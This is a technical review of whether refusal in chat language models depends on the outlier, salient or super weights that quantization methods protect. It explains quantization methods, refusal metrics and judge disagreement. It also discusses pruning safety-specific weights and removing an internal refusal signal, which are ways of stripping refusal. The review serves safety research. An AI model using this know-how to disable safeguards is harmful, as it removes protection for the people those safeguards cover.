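# Does refusal in language models depend on the outlier weights that quantization protects?

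## How quantization rounds a model, and how refusal is trained and measured

Quantization compresses a language model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Most of these numbers are weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each, and storing them at 4 bits instead cuts the memory needed to about a quarter. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (Rakka, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Google's Gemma 3, whose 27-billion-weight version shrinks from 54 gigabytes to 14.1.

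Rounding a model's weights does some damage, and much of it comes from a few unusually large values, or outliers. Many quantization methods therefore protect a small set of weights from rounding. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a quantized model sometimes refuses less often than the original did, even when its answers look as good as before. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found several such cases among six models of up to about 7 billion weights. This raises the question of whether quantization methods protect the weights behind refusal or round them. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from open models of 1 to 72 billion weights, because the experiments require access to the weights.

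### Layers, weights and activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers that each change it slightly. The numbers in these vectors are called activations. Unlike weights, they depend on the input, and the model computes them afresh for every token. Each position in the vector is called a channel.

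*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of some 200 works, describes seven weight matrices in a standard layer. Four belong to attention, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The query, key and value projections produce the inputs to this step, and the output projection mixes the results back into the token's vector. The other three belong to the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each token separately. Its gate and up projections expand the vector into a wider one, and its down-projection contracts it again. Jokar calculates that the MLP holds 66.8% of a layer's matrix weights in Llama-2-7B and 80.8% in Llama-3-8B. A random sample of weights would therefore fall mostly in the MLP, which matters when interpreting a study that reports finding "safety weights" there.

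All seven matrices compute each output by multiplying every input channel's activation by a weight and adding the products. Each input channel has its own column of weights. Rounding a weight shifts the output by the rounding error times the activation, so an error that is harmless in a column with small activations can do damage in one with large activations.

### A 4-bit grid and its scale factor

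Four bits can encode sixteen values. The simplest scheme, symmetric uniform quantization, uses fifteen of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7, plus one shared number called the scale factor, which gives the distance between neighbouring levels. Rakka and colleagues give the usual rule for a grid of b bits:

scale = largest absolute value / (2^(b−1) − 1)

To quantize a weight, divide it by the scale and round to the nearest whole number. To use it later, multiply back.

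If the largest weight in a matrix is 0.8, the scale is 0.8 / 7, or 0.114. A weight of 0.30 becomes 0.30 / 0.114 = 2.6, which rounds to 3 and is converted back to 3 × 0.114 = 0.34. This error is tolerable, and no weight in the matrix moves by more than half a step, or 0.057.

Adding one weight of 8.0 raises the scale to 8.0 / 7, or 1.14. Every weight below 0.57 in absolute value then rounds to zero, and the few between 0.57 and 0.8 in absolute value become 1.14 or −1.14. The outlier therefore reduces the rest of the matrix to three values.

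Real weight matrices have roughly the distribution that causes this problem. *From a Lossless (~1.5:1) Compression Algorithm for Llama2 7B Weights* (Liguori, 2024) plots the weights of Llama-2-7B and shows many small values and a few large ones in the attention and MLP matrices of all 32 layers. Activations are worse, with the largest channels reaching ten or more times the size of a typical one in some cases, according to Jokar.

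Some methods clip the outliers in moderation, because reducing the largest values makes the step smaller for everything else. But the extreme values matter to how well the model works. Jokar cites a 2022 experiment by Dettmers and colleagues in which zeroing the outlier channels hurt a model far more than removing the same number of channels at random.

A remedy that uses fewer resources is to share each scale among fewer weights. The query matrix in a layer of Llama-2-7B has about 16 million weights. With one scale per tensor (that is, per matrix), a single outlier coarsens the grid for all of them. A per-channel scale for weights usually covers one row, so an outlier affects only about 4,000 weights. Per-group quantization splits each row into blocks of, say, 128 weights, so an outlier affects only the other 127 weights in its block. However, scales also take up space. One 16-bit scale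 for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight, and a separate scale for every weight would eliminate the compression.

With smaller groups, an outlier affects fewer values, but it still damages those in its own group. Jokar's running example is a group of sixteen values with one outlier, whose peak is 3.7 times the group's root-mean-square value, close to the maximum of 4 for a group that size. Newer hardware formats use groups about that small (16 values in NVFP4, 32 in MXFP4). *OSC* (2026), which proposes a way to separate outlier channels, still describes extreme outliers as a formidable challenge for these formats.

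### What gets quantized, and with what data

Engineers can quantize a language model's weights, activations, and key-value cache. The cache stores the key and value vectors that attention has computed for earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In long conversations, it can take more memory than the weights. In the shorthand for quantization settings, W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4 means 4 bits for both.

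In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) compressed only the cache and left every weight at 16 bits. A loss of refusals in that experiment can therefore provide evidence about outlier channels, but it cannot show that refusal depends on outlier weights.

Most of the methods discussed here are forms of post-training quantization, which rounds a finished model without retraining it. Many of them first run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to see which activations occur. They then choose rounded weights that keep each layer's output on the sample close to the original. A common objective is to minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W is the original weights, Ŵ is the rounded weights and X is the activations that the sample produces.

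A typical sample is small. *Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization* (2026) uses 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens, from C4, a corpus of web pages. The objective has no term for refusal, and ordinary web pages contain few exchanges in which an assistant refuses a dangerous request.

The choice of calibration text matters somewhat, mostly for performance on text of the same kind. *LoopQuant* (2026) compared calibration on C4 with calibration on WikiText2, a set of Wikipedia articles, for two small models at W4A4. Using C4 improved the smaller model's perplexity on C4, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, from 14.00 to 11.86, while average accuracy on other tasks changed only moderately. *GSQ* (2026) found a material effect at 2 bits in a 35-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some parts of the network.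 Parts that the calibration text seldom activates are rounded poorly. Refusal might suffer in the same way if it relies on activations that web text rarely produces, though neither experiment tested that.

Mixed precision means giving different parts of a model different numbers of bits, for example 8 bits for one layer and 4 for the next, or 16 bits for a few columns of a matrix and 4 for the rest. Rakka and colleagues do not count W4A16 as mixed precision, because all its weights get the same number of bits, and this report follows that usage. A method's protected set is the weights it keeps at higher precision or otherwise shields from rounding error.

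### How safety training produces refusal

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model continues any text it receives, harmful or not. It learns to refuse in a later stage of training. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of open models that safety researchers have since studied heavily, describes a three-part method for this stage.

The first was supervised fine-tuning. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour and a safe reply to each, and Meta trained the model to reproduce such replies. After only a few thousand of these demonstrations, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compared several of the model's own answers to a harmful prompt and picked the safest. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the chat model was trained to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Finally,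 in context distillation, the developers generated answers with an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of the prompt, then trained the model to give those answers without the instruction. When asked to write a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version from before the reinforcement learning wrote one, while a later version declined and explained why.

More recent recipes often use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers and needs no separate reward model. DPO tends to reduce over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which is a side effect of the supervised stage. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tuned the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on refusals and benign answers in many languages. Supervised tuning cut its compliance with harmful requests on one multilingual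 test from 15.9% to 1.7%, but raised its refusals of closely matched harmless requests from 4.5% to 14.1%. After DPO, refusals of the harmless requests fell to 5.3%, and compliance with harmful ones remained low at 2.0%. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a small study in Hausa, similarly describes the model as learning how to refuse from the supervised stage and when to refuse from DPO.

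These methods all adjust weights that the model also uses for everything else, rather than adding a separate safety module, and quantization later rounds those same weights. The training method may also affect where in the network the model computes refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models of 8 to 9 billion weights with three different methods and found that both the method and the architecture affected how the models computed refusal internally. So a result from Llama-2-chat may not carry over to a model with a different training history.

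### Refusal is narrower than harmlessness

A model refuses when it visibly declines a request, whereas harmlessness is a property of all its output. A model can refuse and still output something harmful, or give a harmless response without refusing.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes asking o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered fully when the request used neutral technical wording, but refused when the same request was worded more bluntly. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the reward on the output instead of classifying the prompt as safe or unsafe. Each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, so an answer that scores 0 for safety gets no reward, however helpful it is. A model trained this way may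 give a safe, general answer where an older one would have refused, so it refuses less without being more harmful.

Refusal does not prevent every kind of harm. The Llama 2 paper tests truthfulness, toxicity and bias separately, and a model could do badly on any of them while refusing every request for bomb-making instructions. Quantization also need not damage safety properties together. In a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that refusal, instruction following and the tendency to deceive worsened independently of one another. This result comes from one small model with 300 samples per test, but it is enough reason not to assume that a quantized model is still safe because it still refuses.

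Refusal may involve more than one internal step. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) draws on a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. If a compressed model stops refusing, it might no longer represent the request as harmful, or it might still do so and comply anyway, and counting refusals doesn't show which.

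### Counting refusals

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that it complies with, according to a stated judge. "Attack" comes from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but researchers also use the term for harmful requests that involve no trick. The two rates need not add up to 100%, since a response may neither refuse nor give any real help.

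Phrase matching is the judging method that takes the least compute. A program searches each answer for strings such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. The alternative is a judge model, either a classifier trained to spot harmful text or a general chat model with grading instructions.

The choice of judge matters more when the effect is small. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automatic judges over identical outputs from Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For a weak attack, a human annotator counted 4.2% and 5.0% of the responses as successes, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One classifier rated Llama-3 more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-2, and another found the opposite. A second attack, which removes an internal refusal signal from the model, had a success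 rate at least 58 percentage points higher than the weak one under every judge. Large drops in refusal are therefore fairly safe to believe whichever judge was used, but differences of a few points are not.

Phrase matching can be an unreliable measure of refusal in quantized models. On a 4-bit version of Mistral-7B, Kadadekar's phrase-based and judge-based refusal rates differed by 65 percentage points. Two judge models agreed with each other much more closely, on 89.9% of 11,470 items, though no human checked their judgments.

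A model can also appear safer because it fails to understand harmful requests. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) distorted the spelling and format of harmful prompts and sorted the answers into four labels, one of them for failure to understand the request. Undistorted prompts had drawn 343 harmful answers. Under one distortion, 299 of those became failures to understand and only 34 became safe responses. Labeling answers only as harmful or not harmful would have made this look like a large gain in safety. The same could happen when heavy rounding leaves a model incoherent, so a low attack success rate is little evidence of safety without some check that the model still works.

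A model's refusal rate on harmful requests also means little without its refusal rate on harmless ones. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B each complied with 0.4% of translated harmful requests, but GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts and Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5%. Xu and colleagues measure the effect of quantization more directly. They take the harmful requests that the original model refused and calculate the share that the compressed model answers. This excludes requests that the original model already answered, so the measure isolates refusals lost to compression.

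### The question in two parts

Whether refusal depends on the weights that quantization protects is partly a question of whether the weights that safety behaviour needs are in the protected set more often than chance or general ability would predict. If a method protects 1% of a model's weights, about 1% of any random selection will be in the protected set by chance. And if the protected weights matter for everything the model does, destroying them will end refusals along with grammar and arithmetic, which would not be evidence of a special link to safety.

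The other part is practical. Quantization methods already compute scores, usually on ordinary text, that estimate how much rounding each weight would harm the model. Could such a score, perhaps computed on different text or for a different objective, find the weights that safety behaviour depends on before rounding damages them?

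## Which weights quantization methods protect, and why

In quantization papers, an "outlier" can be a weight that is large, a weight that multiplies large activations, a weight that strongly affects the model's loss, or one of a few individual weights without which the model stops producing sensible text. A method that protects one of these sets may round most of another, so anyone who claims that refusal depends on outlier weights has to specify which set they mean.

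### Four definitions

W_ij is the weight in row i and column j of a matrix W. It multiplies the activation in input channel j and contributes to output i.

An outlier weight, in the strict sense, has a large absolute value:

|W_ij|

This score needs no calibration data, so it is the same whatever text the model later processes.

A salient weight multiplies large activations. The usual score combines the size of the weight with the size of its channel:

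|W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

Here X_j is the list of activations that the calibration data produces in channel j, and ‖X_j‖ is its norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Some methods use the average absolute activation instead, and others ignore the weight and rank whole channels by activation. *WINDQuant* (2026) multiplies each weight's size by its channel's activation scale and keeps the 2% to 3% of weights with the largest products at 8 bits.

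A sensitive weight is one whose perturbation should raise a chosen loss strongly, according to an estimate from gradients or curvature. If the loss is the model's overall error in predicting text, a common estimate is the (diagonal) Fisher information, which is the squared gradient averaged over the calibration texts:

F_ij = average of (∂L/∂W_ij)²

If the loss is only the error in one layer's output, the estimate comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. With Ŵ_ij as the rounded weight, the score is:

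s_ij = (W_ij − Ŵ_ij)² / (2 [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]_jj)

If the channels are uncorrelated, the score simplifies to half the squared rounding error times ‖X_j‖². When channels are correlated, other weights can offset a weight's rounding error, so the full formula gives that weight a lower score.

If you delete a weight instead of rounding it, the error is the whole weight, and the simplified Hessian score becomes half the square of the salient score, |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖. So the salient score estimates the damage from deleting a weight, while the Hessian score estimates the damage from rounding it. A large weight that happens to lie on a grid level has a high salient score but a Hessian score of zero.

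The Fisher score of a weight W_ij depends on its gradient, which for a single token is the activation in channel j times the gradient at output i. The score is therefore higher when the activation is large or when the output matters more to the final prediction. It doesn't depend directly on the size of the weight.

Finally, a super weight is a single weight whose product with one activation makes up nearly all of an unusually large output:

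output_i = Σ_k W_ik X_k ≈ W_ij X_j

Its removal must also ruin the model's text generation. The formula only finds candidates, and confirming one takes an experiment.

### A row of eight weights

An invented example shows how much these criteria can differ. A row of eight weights shares one 4-bit scale. The largest weight is 1.40, so the step between levels is 1.40 / 7 = 0.20. Two samples of text produce activation profiles A and B, and the last two columns give the typical activation size in each channel.

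| Channel | Weight | Rounded | Error | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.42 | −0.40 | 0.02 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | −0.24 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 1 | 10 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 10 | 1 |
| 8 | −0.11 | −0.20 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |

If a method can protect only one weight, the score it uses determines which one. For the Fisher score, we assume that the row's output matters equally at every token, so the ranking depends only on activation size. For the Hessian score, we assume that the channels are uncorrelated.

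| Score | Choice under A | Choice under B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | channel 1 | channel 1 |
| Weight size × activation | channel 2 | channel 4 |
| Fisher | channel 7 | channel 6 |
| Hessian | channel 3 | channel 5 |

Under profile A, for example, the product score selects channel 2 because 0.62 × 8 = 4.96, while the largest weight scores only 1.40. The Hessian score selects channel 3 because it has an error of 0.09 and an activation of 5. The four scores select four different weights, and changing the text changes every selection except the one based on weight size. If profile A came from web pages and profile B from harmful requests, a method that calibrated on web pages would protect none of the weights that the last three scores select for harmful requests.

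Real matrices are less contrived than this, and the sets do overlap. The example only shows that nothing in the definitions guarantees it.

### Outlier channels in LLM.int8()

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), the first widely used method of this kind, rounds most weights and activations to 8 bits and chooses the exceptions while the model runs. At each matrix multiplication, it finds the input channels with at least one activation above 6.0 in absolute value. It multiplies those channels by their columns of weights in 16 bits, does the rest in 8 bits and adds the two results. Because the method selects channels by their activations, the weights it keeps in 16 bits may be of any size.

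The threshold was chosen by experiment. Quality stopped degrading once the method treated every channel above 6.0 as an outlier. For a model with 13 billion weights, perplexity on C4 was 12.45 at full precision. It rose to 16.48 at 8 bits, even with a separate scale for each row and column, and returned to 12.45 when the method processed the outlier channels in 16 bits.

Outlier activations occur in very few channels. Dettmers and colleagues counted about 150,000 of them in a 2,048-token sequence for a 6.7-billion-weight model, all in the same six channels. Models of up to 13 billion weights had at most seven such channels, or about 0.1% of the total. In smaller models, outliers appeared in only some layers. At around 6.7 billion weights, they appeared in every layer and at about 75% of token positions. This change looked gradual when the researchers plotted it against perplexity instead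 of model size, so 6.7 billion weights is probably not a special threshold.

In the experiment that Jokar cites, researchers set the outlier channels to zero, and perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%. Zeroing seven random channels instead raised it by 0.1%. Zeroing the outlier channels also reduced the largest share of attention that a token gave to any one other token, averaged over the model, from about 40% to about 20%. These results are strong evidence that the model as a whole needs the outlier channels. But the experiment used GPT-2, GPT-J and similar models that had only learned to predict text, so it could not show whether refusal needs these channels more than other abilities do.

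### Salient channels in AWQ

In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the largest weights are the ones to protect when only weights are rounded and activations are left intact. They rounded models from OPT, an open family released by Meta, to 3 bits with one scale per 128 weights, but kept 1% of the channels at 16 bits. They selected these channels by average activation, by the norm of their weights, or at random. The table gives the resulting perplexity on WikiText, where lower is better.

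| Model | Original | All at 3 bits | 1% by activation | 1% by weight norm | 1% at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 14.62 | 119.00 | 16.91 | 98.55 | 109.38 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 23.54 | 11.39 | 22.37 | 24.23 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 46.04 | 10.43 | 48.96 | 42.00 |

Choosing which channels to protect by their activations recovered most of the lost quality in all three models, and protecting even 0.1% of channels lowered OPT-6.7B's perplexity to 11.58. Choosing them by weight norm worked about as badly as choosing at random, and in OPT-13B it was slightly worse than protecting nothing.

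Lin and colleagues suggest that channels with larger activations carry more important features. But the result would also follow from arithmetic, because larger activations magnify the rounding error in the weights they multiply. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. This matters for safety because, if the arithmetic explains the result, a channel could carry a feature essential for refusal and still get a low score because its activations are small.

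AWQ multiplies the weights of a salient channel by a factor s greater than 1 before rounding, and divides the channel's activations by s to compensate. It does this rather than keep the channel at 16 bits because mixing formats within a matrix is awkward for the hardware. The average rounding error stays at about a quarter of a step, as long as the enlarged weights don't exceed the largest weight in their group, which would widen the step. Dividing by s then shrinks that error. In the row above, doubling channel 3 turns 0.29 into 0.58, which rounds to 0.60. Dividing by 2 gives 0.30, so the error drops from 0.09 to 0.01.

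Larger factors eventually do harm. When Lin and colleagues scaled up the top 1% of channels in OPT-6.7B, perplexity improved from 23.54 to 11.92 at s = 2 but worsened to 12.36 at s = 4. At that point the scaling had changed the step size in 21.2% of cases, which made the error larger for the other channels. The finished method therefore searches for a compromise. It sets each channel's factor to

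s_j = (average |X_j|)^α

and tries values of α between 0 and 1, keeping the one that changes the layer's output least. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a variant of the formula that also divides by the average weight size in the channel, raised to the power 1 − α. Under that variant, small weights get a larger boost.

AWQ therefore has no sharp boundary between protected and unprotected weights. Every channel gets a scaling factor, so comparing "AWQ's protected set" with another set of weights requires choosing a cut-off, such as the top 1%. Later papers sometimes describe AWQ as if it had a sharp boundary. For example, *Minimizing the Hidden Cost of Scales* (Abdalla, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) describes AWQ as keeping high-activation channels at 16 bits, which is true of the preliminary experiment but not of the method.

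AWQ takes only channel averages from the calibration data, so it should be less sensitive to the choice of text than methods that fit the rounded weights to the sample. Lin and colleagues tested this with medical abstracts and company emails, calibrating OPT-6.7B on one and testing it on the other. The mismatch raised perplexity by 0.5 to 0.6 for AWQ and by 2.3 to 4.9 for GPTQ, which rounds a matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to offset each error. Both kinds of text are ordinary prose, so the result is little evidence of what would happen with harmful requests.

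### Sensitive weights in SpQR, OWQ and SqueezeLLM

Other methods keep a small share of weights at 16 bits, choosing the ones they estimate would do the most damage if rounded. *SpQR* (Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues, 2023) uses the Hessian score given above to choose up to about 1% of the weights to keep at 16 bits, and rounds the rest to 3 or 4 bits in small groups. Each protected weight takes about 32 bits in total because the method must also store the weight's position.

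SpQR uses extra memory to protect outlier weights because rounding error is very unevenly distributed. In some matrices, 1% of the weights cause more than 75% of the total error. SpQR compressed LLaMA-7B to an average of 3.94 bits per weight with a WikiText2 perplexity of 5.87, against 5.68 for the original and 6.13 for GPTQ at 4 bits. Some of the gain came from SpQR's small quantization groups. But when Dettmers and colleagues varied only the kind of outlier protected in LLaMA-65B, protecting scattered single weights reduced perplexity faster than protecting whole rows or columns, even after counting the extra memory.

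They also mapped where the sensitive weights lie in LLaMA-65B. Some fill whole columns, which matches the outlier channels of LLM.int8(). Others follow attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer, and form stripes in the query, key and output projections but not in the value projection or the MLP. Sensitive weights were more common in deeper layers.

Two details complicate any comparison between SpQR's protected set and a set of safety weights. First, a weight's place in the rounding order affects its chance of protection. SpQR builds on GPTQ, which passes errors on to columns it has not yet rounded, and isolated sensitive weights turned up more often in the last columns, which the researchers think is an artefact of the algorithm. Second, the protected values can change. SpQR may use a 16-bit weight to absorb the errors of many others, so a safety weight could be in the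 protected set and still differ from its trained value.

OWQ, another method from 2023, protects whole columns. It scores each column by summing the squared rounding errors and multiplying the sum by the column's diagonal entry in the Hessian, which grows with the channel's activations. The few highest-scoring columns stay at 16 bits. This selection resembles AWQ's, which is based on activations, except that OWQ can leave a column with large activations unprotected if its rounding errors are small.

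SpQR and OWQ both measure damage to one layer's output at a time. An error there might be harmless by the time it reaches the final prediction, or it might grow. Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *SqueezeLLM*, therefore estimate the effect on the final loss. They start from the standard expansion of the loss around the original weights, where ΔW is the change due to rounding:

change in loss ≈ gradient term + ½ ΔWᵀ H ΔW

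They assume that training has converged, so they set the gradient term to zero. The Hessian H is too large to compute, since it would have 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. So they replace it with the Fisher information and keep only the diagonal, which ignores interactions between weights. The estimated damage is then the sum of F_ij × (W_ij − Ŵ_ij)² over all weights, up to a constant factor.

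SqueezeLLM uses the Fisher score twice. It first replaces the evenly spaced grid with values chosen by clustering, in which each weight counts in proportion to its Fisher score, so the values fall close to the sensitive weights. It then stores 0.45% of the weights separately at 16 bits. These are the 0.05% that are most sensitive by the Fisher score and another 0.4% that are the largest.

Most of SqueezeLLM's benefit comes from the new quantization levels. For LLaMA-7B at 3 bits, perplexity on C4 was 28.26 with ordinary rounding and 7.75 with the new levels. Keeping 0.45% of the weights at 16 bits reduced it further to 7.56, compared with 7.08 for the original model. A study of only the 16-bit weights would therefore miss most of the protection that SqueezeLLM gives to sensitive weights.

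Both scores depend on the calibration text, so the user has some control over which weights are protected. Kim and colleagues used 100 samples from C4 for ordinary models, but for Vicuna, a chat model, they took samples from Vicuna's own training conversations. A developer could use refusals instead, though errors in gradient-based scores would affect how well this works.

### Super weights and massive activations

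The smallest of the four sets has only a handful of members per model. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) connect it with two earlier discoveries. Sun and colleagues identified massive activations, single activations that can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest of a token's vector. Yu and colleagues then identified super weights, which can severely damage a model when perturbed.

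The outlier channels of LLM.int8() are large at most token positions in a big model, whereas a massive activation occurs at only a few tokens, typically the first one in the text and sometimes a delimiter such as a full stop. Sun and colleagues found that its value hardly changes with the input. It therefore carries little information about a particular text and works like a bias, a constant that the network adds to its calculations.

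Attention heads use that constant. Each head must divide 100% of its attention among the available tokens, even when none is relevant. Many heads put most of it on the first token, called an attention sink. The massive activation makes this token's vector easy to distinguish in any text, and the information heads take from it is nearly the same each time. This lets a head do almost nothing when no token is relevant. If the massive activation disappears, the attention shifts elsewhere, and heads add irrelevant material to the vectors of other tokens. Dettmers and colleagues saw the strongest attention share fall after they zeroed outlier channels, which is consistent with this account, although their experiment removed whole channels rather than only the massive activations.

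Super weights help to produce these activations. They sit in the down-projection of an early layer's MLP, where one large weight multiplies one large input and creates a spike in a single output channel. Later layers mostly add to a token's vector rather than replace it, so the spike persists through much of the network.

Yu and colleagues set one super weight in Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity rose by about three orders of magnitude, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other outlier weights, including some larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. When they removed the super weight but restored the activation spike manually, the model recovered only part of its quality, so the weight must do more than create the spike.

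This distinguishes super weights from outlier weights more clearly than any formula. Size alone doesn't identify a super weight, since most weights of the same size are dispensable. Protecting super weights during quantization adds almost no overhead, and Bhandari and Wade note that it can improve models at low bit widths. But removing one is nearly useless as a test of refusal, because everything else fails too. Bhandari and Wade also consider it an open question whether protection that preserves accuracy preserves the internal directions that control behaviour.

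### Do large weights deserve protection?

The methods differ most in how they treat ordinary outlier weights. SqueezeLLM uses eight-ninths of its 16-bit allowance for them, while the experiment behind AWQ found that choosing which weights to protect by their size did not help.

In *ICQuant*, Li, Hanna and colleagues (2025) plotted Fisher scores, a measure of sensitivity, against weight values in Llama-2-7B. Weights in the tails were clearly less sensitive than those near the centre. If this holds generally, a method that stores large weights at 16 bits uses extra memory on the weights that need it least. The direct evidence is thin, because the plot covers only two rows of weights, which Li and colleagues describe as representative.

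Large weights matter to quantization because they widen the range that the quantization levels must cover. In Llama-2-7B, the largest 5% of the weights in a row take up about half of its range, so one of the bits available for each weight goes to covering them. ICQuant gives this 5% a separate grid of levels with the same number of bits. Each grid then covers about half the range, and recording which weights belong to which grid takes roughly 0.3 bits per weight. At a little over 2 bits per weight, ICQuant gave Llama-2-7B a WikiText2 perplexity of 7.21, against 10.79 for SqueezeLLM, which places levels the same way but stores its outliers at 16 bits.

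Li and colleagues also report that moving more weights to the outlier grid helps. They attribute this to the greater importance of the remaining weights. Raising the share from 5% to 8.25% improved Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 6.75 to 6.35 on a version of the test with longer texts. This is weak support, because the average number of bits also rose slightly and Llama-3-70B's perplexity worsened from 5.65 to 5.83.

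Abdalla and colleagues found the opposite with a method that compresses much more harshly. They keep between 1% and 10% of the weights at 2 to 4 bits and reduce the rest to a sign and a shared magnitude, for an average of 1.03 to 1.07 bits per weight. They compared choosing the higher-precision weights by magnitude and by a Hessian score in OPT-6.7B, LLaMA-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Choosing by magnitude gave the lowest perplexity for every model on all three test sets.

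The result from Abdalla and colleagues depends heavily on the setting. A method that reduces each weight to a sign and a shared size shrinks large weights to their group's size, so the largest weights have the largest errors. A 4-bit grid that stretches to fit its largest weight represents that weight much more accurately. The method they used also fits its rounded values to the original weights without using activations, which may favour a score that ignores activations too. They say that Hessian scores work well in methods that divide the matrix into many small blocks, though these methods must store more scales.

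AWQ's negative result applies only to whole columns ranked by their norm, since Lin and colleagues did not test single large weights. Li and colleagues found that large weights are spread evenly along about 97% of rows, with the attention output projection as the main exception. If large weights are scattered, a column's norm is a poor guide to where they are, and protecting the highest-norm columns would miss most of them.

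Much of the disagreement goes away once you distinguish two reasons for keeping a weight out of the quantization grid: the output may be sensitive to error in that weight, or the weight may stretch the grid and cause errors in its neighbours. In the toy row, channel 1's weight of 1.40 has no rounding error, because the largest weight sets the scale and always lands on a level. But storing it separately leaves 0.62 as the largest weight, which shrinks the step from 0.20 to 0.09. Under profile A, this reduces the sum of the squared output errors from 0.33 to 0.02, while storing channel 3 separately, the channel selected by the Hessian score, only reduces it to 0.13. Removing the 1.40 is also the best single choice under profile B.

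SpQR accounts for this second reason by computing a group's error with and without each weight, and SqueezeLLM does so by reserving a separate share of its protected weights for the largest ones. A Fisher score alone does not capture this effect, so separating large weights can still bring large gains even though ICQuant finds those weights insensitive.

When a quantization method stores a large weight separately, much of the benefit goes to the small weights that would otherwise share its scale. If refusal depended on those small weights, protecting the outliers could preserve refusal even though no safety-critical weight was in the protected set.

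## What it would mean for refusal to depend on these weights

The claim that refusal depends on a protected set of weights can mean at least three things. Necessity means the model stops refusing when you remove the set. Disproportion means the set contains more safety-critical weights (those whose removal or damage makes a model stop refusing) than a random set of the same size would. Specificity means damage to the set hurts refusal more than it hurts general ability. An experiment can support one of these claims without settling the others.

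### Necessity, disproportion and specificity

Showing that refusal needs certain weights means little on its own. Refusal trivially needs super weights, because a model without them can't produce coherent text of any kind. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-7B the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is". The intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the model without its super weight favoured "the", at 9.0%. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases would count most of the damaged model's answers to harmful requests as successful attacks, although they would be gibberish.

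Even if a model depends heavily on a weight, rounding that weight may do no harm. If the weight falls exactly on a grid level, as the largest one in the toy row does, quantization leaves it unchanged.

To test specificity, you have to measure general ability alongside refusal. Suppose that removing set A cuts refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 40% and accuracy on general questions from 60% to 58%. Removing set B cuts refusals by the same amount, but accuracy falls to 35%. Refusal depends on both sets, but only set A is specific to safety.

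Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, built specificity into their definition. They scored the weights of Llama-2-chat models on refusals of harmful requests, and again on answers to ordinary instructions. They then subtracted one set of high scorers from the other:

S(p, q) = S_safety(q) − S_utility(p)

Here S_safety(q) is the top q% of weights in each row by safety score, and S_utility(p) is the top p% by utility score. The weights in the first set but not the second are safety-specific, meaning they matter for refusing and much less for ordinary tasks. They made up about 3% of the model.

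This definition complicates any comparison with a protected set. Wei and colleagues use the salient score, among others. A quantization method could use the same score on the same ordinary text to protect the top 1% of weights in each row. If the subtraction removes the top 1% or more by utility, the safety-specific set cannot overlap with that protected set, regardless of which weights refusal depends on. Real methods use other scores and texts, so the overlap may not be zero, but the subtraction still reduces it. A fair comparison would report the overlap both before and after subtracting.

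### Enrichment and coverage

Two ratios describe the overlap between a protected set and the safety-critical weights:

enrichment = observed overlap / overlap expected by chance

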